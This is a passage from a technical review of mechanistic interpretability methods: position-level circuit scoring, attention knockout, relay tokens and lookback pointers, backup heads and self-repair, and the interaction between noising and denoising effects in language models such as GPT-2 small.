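The "Aunt Sally" prompt shows why the query, key and value patches need separate scores. Suppose the induction head at position 14 gives position 6 a weight of 0.9, and reading position 6 with full weight would add 4 to the logit difference. In the corrupted prompt, "Cousin" comes before "Sally", so the key at position 6 no longer matches. If patching this key lowers the weight to 0.1, the estimated effect is $(0.1 - 0.9) \times 4 = -3.2$, ignoring whatever the head reads instead. Patching the value has almost no effect, because position 6 holds "Sally" in both prompts. Patching the query also has little effect, because position 14 holds "Aunt"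 in both. The connection matters for this pair of prompts because they differ in how the head finds "Sally".

Tracking connections between individual token positions takes a lot of computation. With three connections for every pair of positions, one head has 315 connections on a 14-token prompt and about 150 million on a 10,000-token document.

#### Lining up prompts of different lengths

To average scores over many prompts, a researcher has to know which positions in one prompt correspond to which positions in another. This is easy if every prompt comes from one template, but "The war lasted from 1453 to 14" and "The Black Plague lasted from 1346 to 13" have different lengths. Haklay and colleagues align such prompts with a schema, a list of labelled spans that appear in the same order in every prompt. In this example, "war" and "Black Plague" would both belong to the span "subject".

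The method first scores connections between individual tokens. It then adds up the scores of all connections that link the same two spans and averages these sums over the prompts. An algorithm selects the circuit from the averaged scores. To test the circuit, the method translates each span back into the tokens it covers in a given prompt and ablates every connection outside the circuit.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, can write the schemas. It did better when the researchers also told it which tokens most influenced the studied model's output, as estimated from gradients. On the task of completing an end year, Claude put all four digits of the start year in one span without this information, but with it separated the first two digits from the last two, as the human-designed schema did.

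Haklay and colleagues measured faithfulness as the share of prompts on which the circuit's top prediction matches the full model's. On the year task in GPT-2 small, position-aware circuits had orders of magnitude fewer connections than ordinary circuits and were about as faithful. At high faithfulness, they were also much smaller than ordinary circuits on IOI, in both GPT-2 small and Llama 3 8B, and on a gender-bias test in Llama. Schemas written with the gradient information worked about as well as schemas written by people, and slightly better on IOI in Llama.

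Part of this gain comes from counting connections separately at each position. An ordinary circuit has to include a connection at every position or at none, so one useful connection can bring in dozens of useless copies. Removing those copies makes the circuit smaller but doesn't necessarily reveal a new mechanism. It does make the explanation more specific, because the circuit now shows where each step happens.

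Schemas also bring back a little of the original problem, because scores within a span are added with their signs, so opposite effects can still cancel. This can happen much more in a span that covers a whole paragraph than in a span of two tokens. Because the spans have to come in the same order, one schema cannot cover prompts that present the same information in different orders.

### How many routes connect two tokens

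Scoring each connection separately still doesn't reveal the whole route that information takes between two distant tokens. In each attention layer, a signal can either wait at its current position or move forward to any later one. To travel $d$ positions in $L$ layers, it needs $L$ moves of zero or more positions that add up to $d$. The number of ways to do this is

$$\binom{d+L-1}{L-1}$$

Two tokens 10 positions apart are connected by 1 route in a model with one attention layer, 11 routes with two layers and 66 with three. One of the 66 covers the whole distance in the first layer and stays at that position in the other two. Another moves four positions in the first layer, none in the second and six in the third. At a distance of 1,000 positions, three layers allow 501,501 routes, and 32 layers allow about $2 \times 10^{59}$.

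These figures distinguish routes only by position. If each move between positions can also use any of 12 heads, the 66 routes become 66,132, even if a signal that doesn't move can only stay in the residual stream.

Most routes are very weak. If we hold attention patterns fixed, the strength of a route depends on the product of the attention weights along it, so one weight near zero is enough to block it. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) uses these products to set an upper bound on how sensitive the final position can be to each input token. The bound sums over all routes from that token to the final position. Earlier tokens have many such routes, but the last token has only one, because its information has to stay at the same position in every layer.

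The first token's influence can grow quickly with depth, even when attention is perfectly even. In a model with three tokens, the third position is an equal mixture of all three after one layer. The second layer averages the three positions again, but the first position contains only token 1, and the second is half token 1. The third position is now 61 percent token 1, 28 percent token 2 and 11 percent token 3. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) gives the exact formula for any length and depth, assuming that an untrained model spreads its attention evenly. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that in a simplified network without MLPs or residual connections, the first token's share approaches 100 percent as layers are added. This happens even when each layer can read only a short window.

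Trained models do not attend evenly, and their residual streams preserve each token's own information, so these results describe only a tendency of the architecture. They still matter for causal tests, because an early token can affect the output through so many intermediate positions that cutting its direct connection may change very little.

### Cutting the connection between two positions

Researchers cut the attention connection between two token positions with attention knockout, which *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) introduced to study how models recall facts. To stop position 14 from attending to position 6, the researcher sets the score for that pair to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the attention weight zero. Researchers usually do this for every head in the chosen layers.

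Patching the stream at position 6 changes what every later position reads from that position, including positions 7 to 13, so it tests whether the information at position 6 matters. Knockout leaves that information in place and tests whether the computation at position 14 depends on attending directly to position 6.

Cutting a connection in a single layer rarely stops the information, because it can cross in the next layer. Geva and colleagues therefore blocked the connection in nine consecutive layers at a time in a GPT-2 model with 48 layers, and in five at a time in GPT-J, which has 28. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024) blocks it in the last two layers of a small model for the same reason. Blocking more layers at once lets less information through but makes it harder to tell which layers move it.

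Knockout also increases a head's attention to the tokens that aren't blocked, because the softmax redistributes the blocked attention to them (*Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, 2026). If a head gives three tokens weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, blocking the first raises the others to 0.75 and 0.25, two and a half times their original values. A drop in performance could therefore come from the lost information or from the extra weight on the other tokens.

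Control cuts help separate these explanations. *Cultural Binding Heads* studies heads that link a cultural identity to an associated item, and its control cuts the link from a different identity to the same item. For its controls, *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) blocks several other kinds of connection in the same layers. A control is most useful if it removes about as much attention as the main test, since cutting a connection that the head barely uses changes little.

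The hardest problem is that information can reach a position indirectly, through other tokens. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-VL-8B yes-or-no questions about images and blocked the answer position from attending to the question in all 36 layers. Accuracy fell from 58.8 to 53.2 percent when the question came after the image, but didn't fall when the question came first.

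When the question comes first, the image tokens that follow can read it and pass its content on, so this second result doesn't show that the model ignores the question. Abhinandan and colleagues found that an early question changes how the model represents the image, and that blocking the answer position from reading the image lowered accuracy by 9.6 percentage points. As they acknowledge, the knockout measures only what the answer position reads directly from the question, not how much the question matters overall.

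### Tokens that pass information on

Testing for a relay requires interfering with the intermediate positions. The cleanest measurement was made over a very short range, within a single word. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, split ordinary words into fragments, such as "ant", "ic", "ipa" and "tion". They checked how well Llama 2 7B rebuilt the word at the last fragment by comparing the residual stream there with the stream for the unsplit word.

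"Participation" can be split into tokens so that its last three match those of "anticipation". Busigin and Pinter copied the streams at the middle tokens from one such word into the other. The middle tokens are identical, so any damage must come from information the streams had picked up from the first token. In five-token words, each middle position mattered for only two or three layers. These layers came about one layer later with each position further along, so the information moves through the word step by step.

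Replacing all the middle positions together reduced the match by up to 9 percent in three-token words and 21 percent in five-token words. The relays therefore carry only part of the information used at the last fragment. In five-token words, the combined reduction was 1.6 times the sum of the reductions from replacing each position alone, so testing relays one at a time underestimates their effect.

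#### Punctuation that summarises a clause

In an early study, *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found relays over longer distances. They gave Pythia-2.8B short stories in which John loves parties, Mark hates them, and both are invited to a gala. The model then had to complete "John feels very", and they measured the logit difference between "excited" and "nervous".

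Some heads at the end of the text attended to words such as "loves", but others attended mainly to the comma after the clause. To compare the two sources, the researchers patched in values from a story with the opposite preferences. They froze the attention patterns so that the heads would keep attending to the patched tokens. Patching the clauses along with their commas lowered the logit difference by 75 percent. Patching only the words before the commas lowered it by 38 percent. Patching only the two commas, which have no sentiment of their own, lowered it by 37 percent, about half of the full effect.

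Relays mattered more as the distance grew. With no irrelevant text after each preference, patching the period that ended the preference had 0.29 times the effect of patching the words before it. The ratio rose to 0.63 with 10 irrelevant tokens and to 1.15 with 22, the most tested. These results don't show whether the trend continues over thousands of tokens.

Another test used real film reviews that contained at least one comma and that the model classified correctly. Removing the direction that encodes sentiment from every token lowered accuracy by 38 percentage points, and removing it from the commas alone lowered accuracy by 18 points. Removing random directions had almost no effect. A useful further control would be to remove the sentiment direction from an equal number of other tokens, which would show whether commas matter more than those tokens.

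Later work suggests that this use of punctuation varies a lot between models. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, fine-tuned three models on prompts such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" In five of GPT-2's 12 layers, the periods and the question mark were sufficient, because the model still answered well with every other token set to zero, and necessary, because it failed with only these tokens set to zero. The same was true in one of 24 layers in a DeepSeek model and in none of Gemma's.

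The GPT-2 result is not very surprising, because the question mark is the last token of the example prompt and must contain the answer by the later layers in any model that predicts from the final position. A better test replaced only the first period with the one from another prompt, then asked about that prompt's first sentence. In DeepSeek, the model gave the other prompt's answer about 60 percent of the time when the swap was made at layer 4, and about 20 percent of the time at the surrounding layers. In Gemma, the swap had almost no effect.

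*LLM-Microscope* (2025) reports that deleting punctuation and common function words from prompts consistently lowers accuracy on two benchmarks. This is weaker evidence for relays, because the deletions also change the text the model has to understand.

#### Pointers to earlier tokens

A position can also pass on the location of information instead of the information itself. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied stories in which two people each fill a container with a drink. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model then has to say what one of them believes a container holds.

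The researchers call the mechanism a lookback. The model first marks each person, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. It copies the marks for Bob and the bottle to the position of "beer", where they serve as an address. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, the model also copies their marks to the final position, where they serve as a pointer. The query formed from the pointer matches the key formed from the address, so a head at the final position reads from "beer". The head retrieves only the mark "first drink", which a second lookback uses to fetch the word "beer".

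In the main test, the story's first drink was "beer" and its second was "coffee", the correct answer. The researchers replaced the residual stream at the final position with the one from another story, where the answer was "tea", the first drink. In Llama 3 70B, patching after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea". Patching between layers 34 and 52 changed it to "beer", the first drink in the original story. In those layers, the final position must hold something like "the first drink" and not yet the word itself.

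Because of lookbacks, patching a single position can fail to reveal a cause. Some stories also state whether Carla can see what Bob does. The researchers took a story where she can't and patched in activations from one where she can. Patching the sentence about visibility worked in layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, neither patch worked alone, but patching both sets of tokens together did.

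Prakash and colleagues attribute this to each patch changing only one half of a matching pair, either the address or the pointer. A new address or pointer is useless unless the other half is also new. A researcher who tested one position at a time in those layers would therefore conclude that the sentence about visibility had no effect. Patching in the opposite direction should reveal the effect, because changing either half of a matching pair is enough to prevent the lookup.

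#### Testing a relay from both ends

Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) provide the most thorough test of a relay in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B a strip of panels, each containing a shape and a letter, and asked a question such as "What is the letter inside the star?" The model identifies the relevant panel at the word "star" but must answer after a later colon.

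Sixteen of the model's 1,152 heads carry this pointer from "star" to the colon. When the researchers stopped these heads from reading the text, the model kept its original answer in 7.8 percent of cases, compared with 99.8 percent when they did the same to 16 random heads in the same layers.

To test whether the heads are also sufficient, the researchers patched a pointer to a different panel into the position of "star" and let only these 16 heads read the change. The model switched to the letter in the other panel in 89 percent of cases. When they kept the patch but gave the 16 heads their original values, the original answer returned 99.8 percent of the time. Few studies of relays have tested both directions with controls this strong, although the distance here is only a few tokens.

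Punctuation matters in this model too. When several panels contain the right shape, the model lists their letters, and the comma after each letter encodes how far along the strip the list has reached. When the researchers copied this comma's residual stream at layer 20 into a run that had not yet written any letters, the model skipped the first letter in 91 percent of cases, as if it had already written it.

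Each move of information to a new position uses up a layer, so a 36-layer model can't keep updating a record from one comma to the next through a long list. Gandikota and colleagues found that the model instead recomputes its progress at each step from the letters it has already written, which lets it start again from the first layer.

### When no single position restores the answer

In all these cases, researchers could name a position, or a pair of positions, that mattered. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) report a case where they couldn't. TabPFN-2.5 is a transformer that reads table rows with known answers and predicts the answers for new rows. In one experiment, each row had three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the answer was $y = a \cdot b + c$.

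Gupta and colleagues corrupted the input, then restored the clean activations one position at a time. When the model had one new row to predict, there were 265 positions. Restoring the position that holds that row's answer recovered 100 percent of the effect, and the recovery from any other position was negligible at most. With 64 new rows there were 328 positions, and none of them recovered much. They conclude that the computation can't be assigned to a position when the output is an average over many rows.

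The first result is close to trivial because the model's prediction comes from the restored position. Restoring that position is similar to restoring the final position of a text prompt in a late layer.

The second may come mostly from the averaging. Each new row adds one position to the sequence. Even if each row's prediction depends entirely on its own position, restoring one of the 64 positions would repair only one prediction, or about 1.6 percent of an average that weights all rows equally. The effects of the corruption can also cancel across rows, as they can across token positions. Raising $b$ by 3 changes the answer by +3 in a row where $a$ is 1 and by −3 in a row where $a$ is −1. Gupta and colleagues drew $a$ from a distribution centred on zero and report that the average gap between the clean and corrupted outputs was small, which leaves little to recover.

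A second task in the same study is better evidence for a computation with no single location. Its answer was the square of the sum of 50 numbers, so it depended on every column. Restoring any one group of columns recovered almost nothing in any of the 18 layers. But the corruption had changed ten of the numbers, and restoring one group would leave most of them corrupted.

These results may not apply to language models. TabPFN alternates between attention across rows and across columns, and it predicts many rows at once. A language model reads text in order and makes each prediction from one position, so measuring a single next word avoids the averaging that may explain the result with 64 rows.

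The averaging problem carries over to text when the behaviour extends over many words, such as the tone of a long reply. Each word has its own final position, so no single patch can restore the whole reply, even if each word has a simple cause. The task with 50 numbers also has counterparts in text, such as a question about the overall mood of a novel. For TabPFN, the researchers could find out whether averaging is the problem by scoring each row separately while restoring only that row's position. If every row recovered, the computation would have a clear location in each case, and only the averaging would have hidden it.

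## Redundancy and interaction between components

Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a glass bottle. Both rocks hit it at the same moment, and the bottle shatters. Either rock alone would have broken it. An investigator who removes one throw at a time finds that the bottle still shatters, and might conclude that neither rock broke it.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies this example from the philosophy of causation to neural networks. Researchers who ablate components one at a time are in the investigator's position. Premise 2, that intervening on one component measures that component's own contribution, fails here because the result also depends on what the other components are doing.

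The two rocks are a case of overdetermination, in which several causes act at once and each is enough by itself. In preemption, one cause produces the effect before the other can, as when Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives. Removing Suzy's throw still wouldn't save the bottle, because Billy's rock would then break it. In language models, the second cause usually compensates for only part of the loss, so ablating the first does some visible damage. A researcher has to ablate the first cause and search again to find the second.

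### Redundant, joint and additive causes

Redundancy is different from distribution, where a behaviour depends on several components and none is sufficient alone. The components may all be necessary, or each may add a share. Suppose the logit difference is 4 when components A and B both have their clean values, and 0 when both have corrupted values:

| Arrangement | Logit difference with one corrupted | Effect of noising one | Effect of denoising one |
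|---|---|---|---|
| OR: either is enough | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| AND: both are needed | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Additive: each adds half | 2 | 2 | 2 |

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the first two cases to explain why noising and denoising can disagree. Noising one component at a time finds both components in an AND arrangement but neither in an OR arrangement. Denoising does the opposite.

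Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, added the third case and sorted connections in GPT-2 small by type. They ran circuit-finding algorithms on IOI with noising and again with denoising, then classed a connection as AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising did, and additive if both did. As a check, they removed one or two connections into the same component. Removing a second AND connection did little further damage, while removing a second additive connection did much more. The OR connections almost always came from heads with the same function, as expected of duplicates.

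Most circuit-finding algorithms use noising, so they tend to leave out duplicates. When Chen and colleagues combined noising with denoising, removing the resulting circuit damaged the model more than removing a noising circuit with the same number of connections. The combined circuits were no more faithful, so this is another case where a faithfulness score does not reflect redundancy.

It is harder to say how common redundancy is. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that multiple causes in a network usually have additive effects. Chen and colleagues likewise found that additive connections contributed the most to the output. But ACDC yielded roughly equal numbers of the three kinds, while another algorithm yielded mostly additive ones, so the proportions depend heavily on the method. The labels also depend on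 how many connections each search keeps. If the noising search keeps many more than the denoising search, some additive connections will be mislabelled as AND connections.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The best-known example of preemption comes from the IOI circuit, where three name movers copy the correct name into the prediction. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three lowers the logit difference by only 0.28, or 11 percent of its original 2.57, because eight backup name movers make up for most of the loss. Ablating both groups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

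Wang and colleagues, who discovered the backup heads, suspected that they came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so makes spare components useful. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ruled this out as a general explanation by finding similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model trained without dropout.

The study used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, it measured how much the layer's own output added to the logit of the model's top answer. It then replaced that output with the layer's output on other prompts and measured how far the logit fell. The fall should be at least as large as the layer's own contribution, because the replacement also removes information that later layers use, but in most layers it was smaller.

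Later layers compensated for ablated ones. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute more to the answer, while other attention layers barely changed. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Late MLP layers, which often lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less after the ablation. When a middle layer was ablated, these two responses together restored about 70 percent of the drop in the logit.

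Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the remaining 30 percent of the effect is usually enough to reveal the ablated component. But backup can still distort a ranking. If a component adds 1.0 and its backup restores 70 percent of that, it will score 0.3, below a component that adds 0.5 and has no backup.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) extended the work from whole layers to single heads, and from factual prompts to ordinary text. They define self-repair as the gap between the expected and actual fall in the correct word's logit when a head is ablated. If a head adds 0.5 to that logit, and ablating the head lowers it by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but it varied widely from one word to the next. Sometimes the model did better without the head.

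Some heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B also showed self-repair, although no later attention or MLP layer could compensate for them. The cause is the final normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head often makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. Suppose the correct word has a logit of 10, one head contributes 0.5 of that, and removing the head shrinks the divisor by 2 percent. The logit then falls by only about 0.3, although no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30 percent of self-repair.

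### Spares and counterweights

The term "backup" suggests that a component does nothing until the main one fails. Some components may instead always lower the answer's logit, and lower it less when the signal for that answer weakens. Removing a name mover would then reduce this suppression, which would look like other components taking over its role.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair generally works this way. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried slightly more than half of the verdict. They then moved this signal in steps from its normal value to its value for the opposite verdict, rather than simply deleting it. A spare should do nothing until the signal is weak enough, and then switch on.

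Most of the later components tested changed roughly in proportion to the signal. Of 81 neurons and other directions, 52 were counterweights that opposed the signal, 16 passed it on, and 13 showed no reliable response. In the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect fit the same pattern, and all seven were counterweights.

Ahmad and colleagues picked the 81 components because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold for other components. The proportional pattern also holds only between the signal's two natural values, and the response levelled off when the researchers pushed the signal further. The experiment is good evidence that many apparent repairs come from counterweights, but it doesn't rule out spares.

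In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) separated the two explanations in GPT-2 XL. When they ablated the ten heads that contributed most to copying the correct name, the rest of the model restored 0.97 logits. Heads that normally suppress the copied name accounted for 0.32 of this by suppressing it less. The net change in all other heads and MLP layers accounted for 0.51, and normalisation for the remaining 0.14. The 0.51 covers so many components that it could also include reduced suppression by some of them.

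The same study suggests that self-repair may be less of a problem in larger models. Gupta and colleagues compared Pythia models after ablations that directly removed 0.5 logits. The model with 410 million parameters restored about 0.55 logits, slightly more than the ablation had removed, while the one with 12 billion restored only about 0.12. This is partly because the larger model had less suppression to release. On the intact run, suppression amounted to about 5 percent of the logit difference in the larger model, compared with 25 percent in the smaller one.

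Components also commonly oppose each other without any ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) report that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added to the residual stream. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed with it. This pattern does not appear in GPT-2, so it cannot explain the backup heads in that model's IOI circuit.

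### What noising and denoising measure

Self-repair is one case of a more general problem: a component's measured effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show how to measure this dependence. Let $a$ be the clean prompt, $a'$ the corrupted prompt and $M$ the component. Their method compares the outcome $Y$, such as a logit difference, in four runs:

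- $Y(a)$: the clean prompt
- $Y(a')$: the corrupted prompt
- $Y(a', M(a))$: the corrupted prompt with the component's clean output (denoising)
- $Y(a, M(a'))$: the clean prompt with the component's corrupted output (noising)

Denoising measures the pure indirect effect (PIE), noising measures the natural indirect effect (NIE), and the interaction effect (INT) is the difference between them:

$$\text{PIE} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')$$

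$$\text{NIE} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'))$$

$$\text{INT} = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a')$$

Adding the first and third lines gives the second, so $\text{NIE} = \text{PIE} + \text{INT}$.

Suppose the logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt. Denoising a head raises the corrupted run's logit difference to 3, so the head's pure indirect effect is 3. Noising the same head lowers the clean run's logit difference only to 3.7, so its natural indirect effect is 0.3. The interaction is $4 - 3 - 3.7 + 0 = -2.7$. The head appears to account for 75 percent of the behaviour under denoising but only 7.5 percent under noising.

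A negative interaction means the component adds less when the rest of the model has clean inputs, as it would if another component could produce the same effect, and a positive interaction means it adds more, as it would if its effect required other components. In the earlier table, the interaction is −4 for the OR arrangement, +4 for AND and 0 for the additive case.

Researchers define the natural indirect effect differently. Judea Pearl introduced the term in 2001 for what Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the pure indirect effect. They follow a later convention from the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele. The indirect effect that Geiger and colleagues define can match Pearl's definition or VanderWeele's, apart from its sign, depending on which prompt the researcher starts from. Comparing two studies therefore requires knowing which prompt the model was run on and which one supplied the patch.

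The word "pure" is also slightly misleading. Denoising measures a component's effect while everything outside it has corrupted inputs, which is as particular a state of the model as the clean one. Swapping the labels "clean" and "corrupted" swaps the two effects and reverses their signs. Both effects depend on the state of the rest of the model, and when the interaction is large, no single number describes the component's own contribution.

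#### When the interaction is small

Patching a component leaves everything else in the residual stream unchanged at that point. Let $\delta_M$ be the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and $\delta_B$ the change in everything that bypasses the component. Let $\Psi$ be the function that the later layers compute from the stream. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

$$|\text{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\max \|\nabla^2 \Psi\|$$

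The last factor is the greatest curvature of $\Psi$ in the region between the four runs. Curvature measures how far a function departs from a straight line. For example, suppose the component sets one number and the rest of the model sets another, and changing the prompt raises the first by 2 and the second by 3. The interaction is $2 \times 3 = 6$ if the outcome is the product of the two numbers, and 0 if it is their sum, because a sum has no curvature.

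Interactions are therefore small when the two prompts produce similar activations or when the later layers behave almost linearly. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested how much this matters by ranking all the attention heads in a model by each effect and comparing the rankings. A correlation of 1 means that the rankings are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated:

| Task | Corrupted prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
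|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word changed between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI | The two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | Gender changed | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Completing a later year | Start year changed to end in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
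| Completing a later year | Start year changed to end in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

Changing the corrupted prompt lowered the correlation from 0.919 to 0.509 on the same task in the same model. This helps explain why Vig's team, who changed a single pronoun in each prompt, found that the two effects nearly matched and could assume no interaction.

Artificial benchmarks can understate the problem. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction for any component in 99 of 129 small transformers compiled from known programs, so a method could do well on these models and still fail on a trained one.

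### Heads that each ranking misses

The invented example above closely resembles a real head. L9H9, which is head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, is one of the three name movers. The table shows its average effects on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts, along with those of five other heads in the circuit. The corrupted prompts contain three unrelated names, and rank 1 is the most helpful of the model's 144 heads:

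| Head | Group | PIE | INT | NIE | Rank by PIE | Rank by NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L4H11 | Previous-token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 | 62 | 7 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

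L9H6 is a more extreme case than L9H9. Denoising ranks it second, but noising ranks it third from last, as if it hurt performance on the task. A researcher who used noising and kept the 26 highest-ranked heads would discard L9H6, although it is one of the three heads that copy the correct name.

Noising also ranks the backup name movers too low. Wang and colleagues found that four of their eight backup heads behave like ordinary name movers. These four rank between 4th and 12th by denoising, but between 15th and 128th by noising.

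Conversely, denoising gives almost no credit to the nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads, which detect which name is repeated. Only one of them, L5H5, ranks in the top 26 by denoising, while all nine do by noising. This is because the corrupted prompt doesn't contain "Mary" or "John", so if we restore a head that steers the name movers away from "John", they still have no "Mary" to copy.

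Using prompts with a small interaction would not solve this, because noising and denoising can agree while both miss the same components. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues only swapped the two names, the noising and denoising rankings nearly agreed, but noising left all four induction heads out of its top 26. A name is still repeated in the same place after the swap, so these heads' outputs presumably change very little.

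### Interactions among groups of heads

The interaction effect compares one component with the rest of the model as a whole. Researchers usually want to know about a set of components, and the components in a set also interact with one another. For two components, the joint effect of noising is

$$\text{NIE}(A, B) = \text{NIE}(A) + \text{NIE}(B) + \text{xINT}(A, B)$$

where xINT is the cross-interaction. Its sign works the other way round: a positive value means that each component matters more once the other is gone, which is a sign of redundancy. For example, GPT-2 small uses several early MLP layers to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Ablating the second MLP layer alone lowers the score by 0.374, and ablating the third alone lowers it by 0.517. Ablating both lowers it by 1.107, so the cross-interaction is 0.216. Scoring the layers one at a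 time misses about a fifth of their joint effect.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that replacing the outputs of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit with their corrupted values lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Replacing all the heads had a smaller effect than replacing only the circuit's heads on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs.

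Both prompts end with the same token, so corrupting every head's output makes the model predict exactly what it would predict on the corrupted prompt. That prediction should not particularly favour either of the original names. When only the circuit is corrupted, the other 118 heads can still use information from the clean prompt, and they push the model towards the wrong name.

Corrupting those 118 heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is corrupted. Whether the heads help or hurt, and by how much, therefore depends on the state of the circuit. A faithfulness test measures their effect only with the circuit intact.

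#### Why researchers cannot test every combination

Larger groups of components have interactions that can't be found by testing smaller groups. Among $n$ components there are $2^n - n - 1$ groups of two or more, so three components have three pairs and one triple. Researchers could test all 10,296 pairs of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, but the heads form about $2 \times 10^{43}$ groups of all sizes. Testing them all at a billion groups per second would take more than $10^{26}$ years.

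Gong and colleagues avoid part of this search. Their method starts with a set of heads already known to be important, such as the three name movers. It measures the effect of ablating each remaining head, first with the known set intact and then with the known set ablated, and ranks heads by how much larger the effect is in the second case. This difference includes every interaction between that head and any combination of heads in the known set, so the compute required rises only in proportion to the number of heads tested.

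In GPT-2 small, a randomly chosen backup name mover ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time. With the best method that examined only the intact model, the figure was 67 percent. To check that this wasn't a general effect of damaging the model, Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads, matched for depth and for their effect on the output. The 94 percent figure fell to 40 percent, slightly worse than chance.

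The method can find backups for a mechanism only if the researcher already knows that mechanism, so it cannot find two unknown mechanisms that hide each other's effects.

Gong and colleagues also prove that scores from the intact model can fail to distinguish a completely dormant backup from a component that does nothing. Denoising doesn't help because the backup writes nothing on the clean prompt, leaving nothing useful to copy into the corrupted run. Noising it has no effect either, so its interaction effect is zero. Heimersheim and Nanda compare backup heads to OR arrangements, but the comparison works only if the backup is already active. The IOI backups that resemble name movers are partly active, which is why denoising ranks them highly.

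### Interaction as a diagnostic

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that interactions are useful information about how the model works, and they don't recommend trying to remove them from the results. They draw a comparison with epidemiology, citing a study in which alcohol appeared to promote a stomach infection in younger people and prevent it in older people. An average over both groups would have hidden this difference.

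Checking for interactions takes little compute, since it only requires patching each component in both directions. For the heads of GPT-2 small, this takes 288 patched runs and two ordinary runs per prompt pair. A large interaction indicates that the component's score depends on the choice of prompts and on the state of the other components. The sign of the interaction can also suggest what the component does. In the IOI circuit, the name movers have negative interactions, while the heads that detect the repeated name and redirect attention have positive ones.

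A head with a small interaction can still have a much larger effect when other heads are ablated. The backup head L10H2 has an interaction of only −0.07, but its natural indirect effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers are ablated. A negative interaction doesn't identify a backup either. Three of the four backup heads that resemble name movers have negative interactions, yet their effects barely change under the same ablation. Only group ablations revealed these differences. Wang and colleagues had also already worked out what each group of heads does, and the signs of the interactions would be harder to interpret in a circuit whose functions are unknown.

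Vaidyanathan and colleagues used short prompts, so we can only infer how these interactions affect explanations of long texts. Corrupting a distant passage could change activations at thousands of later positions. Both $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$ could then be large, and the bound would allow large interactions. But the bound is only an upper limit, so the interactions could still be small.

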